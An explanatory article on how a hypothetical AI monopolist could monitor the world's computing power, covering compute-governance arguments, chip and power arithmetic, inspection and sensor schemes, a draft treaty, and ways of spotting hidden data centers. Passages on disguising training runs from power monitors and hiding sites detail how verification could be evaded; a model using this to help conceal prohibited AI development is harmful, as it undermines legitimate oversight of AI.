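# Worldwide Monitoring of Computing Power to Enforce a Permanent AI Monopoly

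## What would a permanent AI monopoly have to police?

A permanent AI monopoly is a hypothetical arrangement in which one state, coalition or institution builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and permanently stops everyone else from building it. To keep its position, the monopolist would have to find and shut down every unauthorised attempt, including covert projects. No government has tried this. The practical literature deals mostly with cooperative agreements, in which states all limit their AI and check on one another, but a monopolist would use much the same tools. Most of those tools monitor compute, which means the computing power used to build or run AI systems and the hardware that supplies it.

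The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea in his 2006 paper *What Is a Singleton?* He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful AI system would qualify, and the term is neutral about whether the arrangement is good. An AI monopoly is narrower, since the monopolist would not need to control matters such as taxation. It would still need the power to stop challengers everywhere, even though AI technology spreads easily.

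A lead in AI shrinks as researchers publish, staff change employers and thieves copy models. To make the lead last, the leader has to use it to hold others back, and the usual argument is that military strength would make this possible. Even writers in Lawfare who think the AI race is misguided accept that the winner might gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance". Such dominance would let the monopolist punish a rival project, but someone would first have to find out that it exists and where it is, so a permanent monopoly would depend on detection at least as much as on force.

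### What a training run consumes

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers create one in a training run, in which computers process an enormous body of text, images or other data and, after each batch, adjust the parameters slightly to improve the outputs. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The total rises with the number of parameters, the quantity of data and the number of passes over it. Using the finished model, called inference, takes very little arithmetic per answer by comparison.

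A run also takes electricity and people who know how to set it up, but the hardware is the easiest part to see. AI chips are processors for AI work, usually data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), and a large run connects thousands or tens of thousands of them over a fast network. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data centers that can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars to build, and go through a complicated process to get permits and power. It cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers in 2023 had a capacity of around 100 megawatts, probably the size of the one that trained OpenAI's GPT-4. That count predates most of the present building boom.

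### Why proposals target compute

Sastry and colleagues gave the case for governing AI through its hardware what has become its standard form. They point to four properties.

Compute is detectable because big runs need big sites, most of which are easy to spot on satellite images. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny others its use, by cutting its power if necessary, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Unlike a chip, a published algorithm can easily be copied by anyone, as the US government found when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent.

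The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips in the 10-nanometre class and below. Its factories, or fabs, rely on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs. Sastry and colleagues add that all this could change.

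Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties. They rated algorithms low for both detectability and excludability, and data low for detectability. A finished model is also hard to detect and measure. A single copy runs on a modest amount of hardware and can be sent over the internet. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, and spies and hackers may steal those of other models. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use models cannot contain the worst risks alone, and that a regulator has to act earlier, on development. A monopolist would have even more reason to act early. It would have to stop rivals' training runs, because afterward it would have to track down copies of the model, and it would have to protect its own files from theft.

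The same paper notes that an owner might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though it reports no known case of an AI supercomputer hidden that way as of 2024. It adds that an observer who finds a site still cannot tell from outside which computations run there, since most data centers mix AI with other work.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, repeats the four arguments but first adds another, that compute is necessary. The compute used to train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and the Board expected the dependence on it to grow. The other arguments rely on this claim, because a monopolist could find and count every large cluster on Earth and still fail if advanced AI came to need only a small one. Algorithmic progress, the discovery of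 methods that reach the same capability with less compute, makes that more likely, and Sastry and colleagues list it among the limits of their approach.

### From FLOP to chips

A rule usually needs a compute threshold, a number of FLOP or of chips above which it applies. The two convert into each other:

chips needed = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × time)

Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would take roughly 2,900 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips running for 100 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so a reasonable working assumption is that a real run achieves 40% of that peak, a share known as utilisation. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds,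 each chip completes 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the number of chips needed is 10²⁵ divided by that figure. Analysts convert other hardware to H100-equivalents, so a chip four times as fast counts as four.

The run in this example takes about 290,000 chip-days, so a project willing to wait a year needs about 800 H100s. A cap on chips therefore limits total FLOP only if it also rests on an assumption about how long a covert project could go unnoticed. At their rated 700 watts each, 2,900 H100s draw about two megawatts before cooling and networking, a small fraction of the power used by a 100-megawatt site. The argument that compute is easy to detect is strongest for the largest runs and weakens as the runs that worry the monopolist get smaller.

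### Three scopes of monitoring

The character of the monitoring depends most on how small a computing system the monopolist must track. A frontier-only regime watches only the largest data centers. A small-cluster regime covers every group of more than a few AI chips, which brings in universities, start-ups and minor cloud companies. An all-hardware regime covers every capable computer, including home machines.

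A standard server with eight H100s would need about 99 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation, so a monopolist could ignore it. If algorithmic progress cut the requirement a hundredfold, to 10²³, the same server would finish in about a year, and a frontier-only regime would miss it.

Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale and non-AI compute alone, partly to protect privacy, and they list the concentration of power among the dangers of compute governance. Their advice supports monitoring only frontier compute. But they were writing for policymakers who want to reduce risk and can tolerate some evasion. A monopolist who wants to prevent rivals from ever emerging can tolerate much less, and so has a continuing reason to extend monitoring beyond frontier compute.

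### Consent and its absence

Verification, or checking whether others are keeping to a rule, differs greatly depending on whether they have agreed to be checked. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a long explainer on the forum LessWrong, separates methods that one state can use alone from methods that need both states. Methods are strong when the other side consents. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work on site beside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them and examine the hardware by hand, much as inspectors do at a nuclear plant or a bank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has drafted a treaty along similar lines. States have a motive to accept such intrusion if the same limits bind everyone, because each wants proof of the others'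 restraint and can get it only by offering proof of its own.

A monopoly removes most of that motive. The limits bind everyone except the monopolist, which would presumably not open its own laboratories to the states it excludes. Some states might still sign in return for protection or access to the monopolist's AI. Those that do not sign would declare no data centers and admit no inspectors, so the monopolist would have to rely on remote observation and its control of supply.

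The UN Scientific Advisory Board considered an easier version of this problem, verification between rivals that lack "cooperative access and trust". This would require chips that detect and respond to tampering, joint audits to rule out secret backdoors, and secure supply chains and data centers. Even then, a developer could rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction. The Board found no consensus on whether hardware could do the checking between states. Some experts estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. Those estimates are for states that both accept the equipment, so they seem too optimistic for one-sided enforcement, except perhaps where the monopolist controls the chips' manufacture and can build the mechanism in before sale.

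The United States already practises a limited form of one-sided control. Its Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, though smugglers regularly try to evade the rules, and in November 2026 it extended the restriction to rented computing. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives a company from one of those countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold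 is well below the capacity of the largest sites.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule appears to cover services that non-US companies provide outside the United States, which the department had earlier treated as beyond its authority. No foreign government had to consent. Enforcement relies on record-keeping and the threat of losing supply. Exporters must keep records of how a data center checks its customers, and operators who already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk being cut off from future exports. That threat works on firms that want American chips, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it may still buy under licence while it builds up its own chip industry. He describes that industry as "many years behind", though he has an interest in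 saying so.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No compute-monitoring regime exists. Several jurisdictions require developers to report on their own systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2025 that such reports do not replace outside checks. Malaysia may soon go further. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The United States never enforced the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a broader scheme that would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, and has since dropped it.

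The main American initiative does not cover hardware. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that tests the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. At a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will look at how the signatories' own models behave, so their work will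 not help a government find out who else is training one.

Talks between the United States and China have also avoided chips, at least in public. In September, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. No report of the meeting mentions verification of compute.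 In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

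## How would known data centers be checked?

To learn what the chips in a known data center are doing, a monopolist needs records from the operator, instruments on the site, or information from the staff. The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed. It assumes that states have signed an agreement and will let inspectors in, so its findings apply only partly to one-sided enforcement.

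The plan from Baker and colleagues is also limited to activity that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. It relies on sampling and estimation, which have trouble telling a small violation from statistical noise, so it suits a regime that covers only frontier AI. A monopolist who wanted to police small clusters would need more precise methods.

### The sequence of checks

Inspectors would first visit the site, count and record the chips, and set up cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this low-tech step could start immediately if the host grants access. The operator would then declare its large workloads and hand over the models, code, data and intermediate results through a system that keeps them confidential.

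Inspectors would then check whether the declared work happened. During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Inspectors would pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and check whether the result roughly matches the later one. For inference, they would regenerate a random sample of the answers. The results would rarely match exactly because hardware introduces small random differences, but in some training experiments these were much smaller than the differences caused by a false declaration.

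An operator might still construct a false history that passes the test. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring that the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data be verifiably random, and by checking that each checkpoint has partly memorised the most recent training data. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have tested these defences only a little and that new attacks remain possible. Non-AI work such as physics simulation needs its own version of the test.

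Even a perfectly honest declaration may be incomplete, and so inspectors also have to show that the chips did nothing else.

### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues call this step compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much the chips worked in total, then how much of that the declared work explains. In the simplest version they measure total work in chip-hours, which electricity meters on the servers can supply, and calculate the rest:

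chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose inspectors watch a site with 10,000 H100s for 90 days. The site's capacity over that period is 21.6 million chip-hours, and the meters record 20 million chip-hours of activity. The operator declares training and inference totalling 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the sampled re-runs support this. An H100 at its peak performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the inspectors assume 40% utilisation, the declared work should have taken about 16 million chip-hours. That leaves about 4 million unexplained, enough for a hidden run of almost 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

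The remainder is a reason to ask further questions, but it doesn't by itself prove there was a hidden run. If the operator's programs achieved only 32% utilisation, the declared work would have taken all 20 million chip-hours, leaving none for a hidden run. Utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the engineers' skill. If inspectors assume too high a figure, they will accuse honest operators of hiding work, but too low a figure leaves room for a covert project. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping operators to reach it.

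A modest covert project is also easiest to hide at the largest declared data centers. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is 35% of the activity in this example and easy to detect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 3.5%, or 0.35% at a site with ten times as many chips. That is smaller than the 1–2% by which throughput varied with the time of day alone when Meta trained its Llama 3 model.

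Inspectors can also use a site's electricity consumption to estimate the maximum number of operations it could have performed, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses this approach to derive a conservative upper bound on hidden work. The estimate is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. A third method compares the detailed pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared workload should produce.

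Compute accounting is one part of a larger scheme. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that rely on devices and three that rely on people. Each is designed to catch a violation on its own.

### Security features in the chip

Many modern chips have secure boot, which lets them run only system software that an approved party, usually the manufacturer, has signed. Baker and colleagues propose that this software log the code, data and models that the chip handles and sign the log with a secret key that the operator cannot read. Inspectors would compare the signed logs with the declaration and use a running count stored in the chip to detect missing logs. This layer gives inspectors the most direct view of the computation, because with the others they have to infer it from outside.

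Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced a related feature, Confidential Computing, which lets an approved program work on data without exposing it. Neither feature seems ready to withstand attacks by a government that owns the data center. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel reports that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers typically cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

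A monopolist that controlled chip production could also make chips that stop working unless it renews their licences. Baker and colleagues think this power could be abused and want several parties to approve any use of it, but under a monopoly there would be no other party to give approval.

### Network taps

The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, because each one works on part of the problem and they must combine their adjustments to the model's parameters. A network tap copies data as it passes between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare a sample of the copied data with the traffic that the declared program should generate.

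A tap next to each chip would reveal the most, but it would have to intercept terabytes per second on proprietary connections that manufacturers would need to redesign. Taps between servers would handle about a tenth as much data and reveal less. Either kind could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so inspectors would have to sample the data or process it as it arrives. Nobody has yet worked out how to use captured traffic to show that a cluster ran only the declared program.

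*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device at the data center's outer boundary that would record the time and a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data changes the code. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared workloads produce the same hashes. The paper gives a schematic design and leaves others to decide which workloads to permit.

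Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler approach, in which inspectors restrict the network. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but limit their connection to the rest of the site. That connection would easily carry text answers but would be too slow for the exchanges that a large training run needs. This requires physical access and only minor changes to existing equipment, and no one has to see the operator's code.

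### Analog sensors

Analog sensors measure physical side effects of computing, such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors can fit them to existing machines and compare the readings with those expected from the declared work. High precision might require a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

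This layer of monitoring has advanced fastest in 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objected that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gave a false-alarm rate. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) had reported one. During a training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication together. The paper's program tracks this rhythm in the power use of a whole facility, even when its pace drifts. On simulated data, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a site that had declared only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two power readings a second.

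They also tried eight ways of disguising a run, and only one was effective against the tracker. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, however, the tracker still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the disguise also forced the operator to use 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. The extra compute helps an enforcer because it means a covert project needs more chips. Real facilities are messier than simulated ones, however, so results there may differ.

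Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor loop around the supply to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to real GPUs, and built a statistical model of permitted work from the readings. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

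Two problems make it difficult to extend this result to a full data center. First, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single event gives only a rough rate, but if it held for 10,000 separate monitors, inspectors would face around 27,000 false alarms a day. Second, the method needs a recording that covers all permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor sounded almost constantly during real idle time, which would at least make the mistake obvious. When the recording included prohibited training, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to control the site while making the recording, which an unwilling host would be unlikely to allow.

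### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to its Gemini models, and these lists leave out most of the staff who build and maintain the data centers. Baker and colleagues propose programs that ask employees to compare what they know with their employer's declarations. An employee could help by noticing a wrong figure, even without having witnessed a violation.

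Because a government can monitor its citizens' computers and phones, one proposal is for relevant employees to regularly visit a building the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. Rewards could also help, as with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that their tips lead to. Such programs need no new technology and could start soon.

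Interviews can work even on staff who do not intend to reveal anything, because inspectors question them separately and compare their answers with one another and with the declaration. Interviews too could start quickly, but a small and loyal group may be able to give consistent answers, and it is unclear how often interviews would succeed. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because of the potential for abuse.

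National intelligence services can gather information from human sources, intercepted communications and computer networks, and compare it with what the operator has declared. They have decades of practice and can work without the host's cooperation, so a monopolist could use this layer in full. Whistleblowing would continue in a weaker form, without the routine visits, and formal interviews would mostly disappear. All three layers would weaken if AI systems did more of the work of building AI, because fewer people would know what a site was doing.

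### How far off is a working system?

The three personnel layers could begin soon, but the technical ones could not. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart say most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of development, although they think engineers could design, test and begin to retrofit one type of secure processor attached to AI chips in about two years.

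By 2025 this research had received little funding. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for secure-processor research in 2024 and a further $2–10 million announced for hardware mechanisms in 2025. The plans also assume that states will cooperate in testing and installing the equipment. Without that cooperation, a monopolist could still develop the sensors on its own, but it would have to use coercion to install them in foreign data centers.

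### The MIRI draft agreement

The most specific design, the MIRI treaty, would avoid much of this delay by keeping inspectors on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's text, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Its numbers are best guesses that negotiators could change.

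| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for many models that existed in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

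The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. A building with two standard eight-H100 servers would therefore be covered once it added a third. Scher and colleagues chose the limit to match the draft's FLOP thresholds. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. The limit thus leaves room for some unapproved runs in the monitored range, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

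Governments would have 120 days to gather all covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days. Any planned transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and approval, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

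An operator planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors representing both the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing and confirm that it used only techniques from an authorised list. The coalition's technical body could then ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Hardware that could take over some of their work might need another two to five years of development, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues adopt.

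The two main powers in this design inspect each other and both accept the ban, which is very different from a monopoly. The rules for outsiders are closer to a monopoly, because countries that stay out of the agreement may not own or operate AI chips, or the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A monopolist could copy the registers and thresholds far more easily than the use of resident inspectors, which depends on mutual consent.

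### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

Much of the approach to checking known data centers borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

| IAEA practice | Counterpart at a data center | Main difference |
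|---|---|---|
| Inspectors measure nuclear material and compare it with the operator's books | Compute accounting | Material remains to be weighed again, while a chip-hour leaves nothing behind |
| Tamper-evident cameras watch stored material | Cameras watch the chips and sensors | A camera shows that a chip stayed in place, but not which program it ran |
| Inspectors compare a plant with its design during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes | They look for hidden rooms that could hold chips | Many AI sites are already in operation |
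| Inspectors read instrument logs on site with the owner present | The same for power meters | Records of AI work can contain far more trade secrets |
| National agencies supply tips | The same | Little difference |

Nuclear inspectors also work with a more stable threshold. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and that figure stays fairly stable because it depends on physics. At a data center, algorithmic progress steadily shrinks the amount of unaccounted-for computing that inspectors can safely ignore. Compute also has many more legitimate uses than plutonium, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points out.

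Others would also learn very little from a refusal, because a state that never agreed to a monopolist's inspections would probably refuse them whether or not it had a covert project. When a state that has accepted nuclear safeguards blocks an inspection, by contrast, others can presume that it has something to hide.

### Protecting secrets

These checks could expose model weights, training methods and users' private data. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that inspectors supply and run to repeat samples of the declared work. The operator controls the outside of the room that holds the cluster, blocks its communications and lets only a tiny amount of information out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Confidential Computing aims for the same result inside a chip, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests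 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. With the gateway device, inspectors would hold hashes rather than the data.

The instruments might contain spying equipment. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides vet and that have no internet connection. They would also let the operator take apart a random sample. Some of the protections conflict. Confidential Computing, for example, encrypts the traffic between chips, so network taps cannot read it unless the operator shares the keys. Scher and Thiergart call a data center that both sides trust "a tall order".

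All of these arrangements depend on the inspected side being able to control access to its site and reject devices it does not trust. Under a monopoly it might lose that power. The inspector would also be the only party allowed to build advanced AI, and would have strong reason to use what it learned. Operators would therefore have reason to resist the checks even if they had no covert project to hide.

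## How would hidden data centers be found?

Inspecting declared data centers does not stop an owner from training a forbidden model at an undeclared site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centers, grouped by the cooperation they need. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI companies need the consent of the country under suspicion. Devices that report a chip's location or use need rules for chip manufacturers. Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need nobody's consent. The paper calls these five methods national technical means, a term from arms control.

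These five methods were described for states that have signed an agreement, but a monopolist could use them with little change, since states already watch one another in these ways. However, it would lose some of the help a treaty provides. Parties to a treaty can promise to exchange data and not interfere with each other's satellites, but a state that had signed nothing could obstruct both. The monopolist would also need its evidence before the covert project had finished a model.

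### The physical size of a training run

How much there is to see depends on the size of the training run. The same formula as before, again assuming 40% utilisation, gives the number of H100s. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. As a rough check, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 GPUs and about 300 megawatts of power, or 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

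The table estimates what an outsider might notice about three sizes of run, using a price of $30,000 per chip. The floor space is based on the announced plan for a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which allows 100,000 square metres for 100 megawatts. Builders can pack AI chips more tightly than that, so the real areas may be smaller.

| Size of a 100-day run | H100s | Power | Price of chips | Floor space |
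|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | $8.7 billion | 400,000 m² |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $87 million | 4,000 m² |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | $8.7 million | 400 m² |

The largest run needs as much electricity as about 330,000 American homes. A site that size needs substations, long rows of cooling equipment and often its own gas turbines, and thousands of people work on building it. The middle case resembles a modest factory. The smallest needs 36 servers, which sit in a room about the size of a basketball court and use as much power as about 330 homes. From the street, the building could look like an office block or a supermarket.

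A project that trained more slowly or used newer chips would draw less power and be harder to detect. Spread over a year, the 10²⁵ run would draw only about 1.1 megawatts. Newer chips do more arithmetic for the same energy, and a threefold improvement would cut the 10²⁷ run's draw to about 130 megawatts.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Searching for suspicious buildings would turn up almost no evidence of runs near that size, so Scher and colleagues plan to enforce the treaty's limits by tracking chips and checking how owners use them.

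### Satellite images

Ordinary satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better are good enough to identify the parts of a large data center. An analyst can look for a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, then for cooling towers with big circular fans, rows of backup generators beside the hall, and substations, which appear as open concrete lots full of thin metal structures. A warehouse may have a similar roof, but it will have loading bays and trucks around the edges.

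The Federation of American Scientists tried this at two sites. At Ajman, the developer Khazna announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the day before supports the claim. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

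An analyst estimated how much power the finished Colossus data center in Memphis could use by looking at its substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third was about as large as the second, so the analyst inferred that its capacity was also about 150 megawatts, and the utility's announcements confirmed this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, instead estimates power from the number and type of cooling units. For Colossus, this method gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published 300 but is too wide for an inspector who wants to count chips.

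Overhead pictures also exposed a breach of the rules in Memphis, where the authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Critics of the site commissioned a flight to photograph it in April 2025, and the pictures showed 35 turbines. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The critics could arrange the flight because they lived in the same country and already knew the site's location.

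In both studies the analyst started with an address. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite photographs work well for tracking construction but poorly for finding data centers from scratch. One reason is that little changes outside a building once it is finished. Another is that the site of a future data center may not be recognizable as one. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards, but an analyst could not have learned from it that Khazna was going to build a data center there.

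The study is also limited to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities and have no distinctive appearance. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run on H100s is well within the method's range, but a 10²⁵ FLOP run uses less than a tenth of the power at the lower limit.

Public maps have the same bias toward large and well-documented sites. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub combines satellite images with permits and company disclosures. When it opened in November 2025, it covered a little over a dozen very large facilities and was meant to track construction in the United States. A monopolist would need to cover every country, including those that publish no permits.

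A monopolist could afford satellite images of an entire country. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. Even if software sorted the images first, people would have to investigate the sites it flagged. The IAEA uses satellite images to check states' declarations and to plan inspections, but a monopolist would often have no right to inspect the sites it found.

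### Heat and electricity

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging a particularly promising way to find sites that ordinary photographs miss. At Ajman's density, a data center gives off about 1,000 watts per square metre of floor, roughly what a roof receives from the midday sun, and it does so all night. A site of 400,000 square metres would therefore be conspicuous, but one of 400 square metres would be hard to distinguish from a town's bakeries, laundries and cold stores. Steelworks and power plants are also hot, so even a large heat source would need further investigation to confirm that it is a data center.

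A hidden data center also needs a source of power. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could obtain grid data by espionage or place its own instruments to measure activity on the grid. They expect these methods to catch only large violations. They cite as a precedent economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported economic growth and concluded that the growth figures might be too high.

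National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal a single data center. A 400-megawatt site running all year uses 3.5 terawatt-hours. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the site would add 0.035%, much less than the normal change from one year to the next. Investigators would need figures for individual substations and lines, which are easiest to get in countries with open records. A site that generated its own power might not appear in grid data, although large generators produce exhaust and need fuel, which investigators might detect.

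Unusual locations change which of these signs can be detected. Strider, a private intelligence firm, lists underwater data centers among Chinese AI projects. Seawater carries off the heat, so a satellite would detect little, but ships have to lower the equipment into place and a cable usually has to supply power. In orbit, a four-megawatt data center would need about 10,000 square metres of solar panels at 30% efficiency, about four times the area of those on the International Space Station. Other governments could hardly miss the launches or the finished object, but they could not easily find out what it was computing.

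### Construction, suppliers and money

Planning applications can also reveal large data centers. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building* explains that developers in the United States often hide a planned data center behind a code name and a vague description such as "technology campus". In Coweta County, Georgia, early discussions of "Project Sail" concerned rezoning rural land for light industry. It is now a plan for nine buildings with more than four million square feet. Residents who read such applications can look for a large plot near high-voltage lines, a new substation or many backup generators. These companies wanted commercial privacy and were not breaking a ban, but they still had to file public documents.

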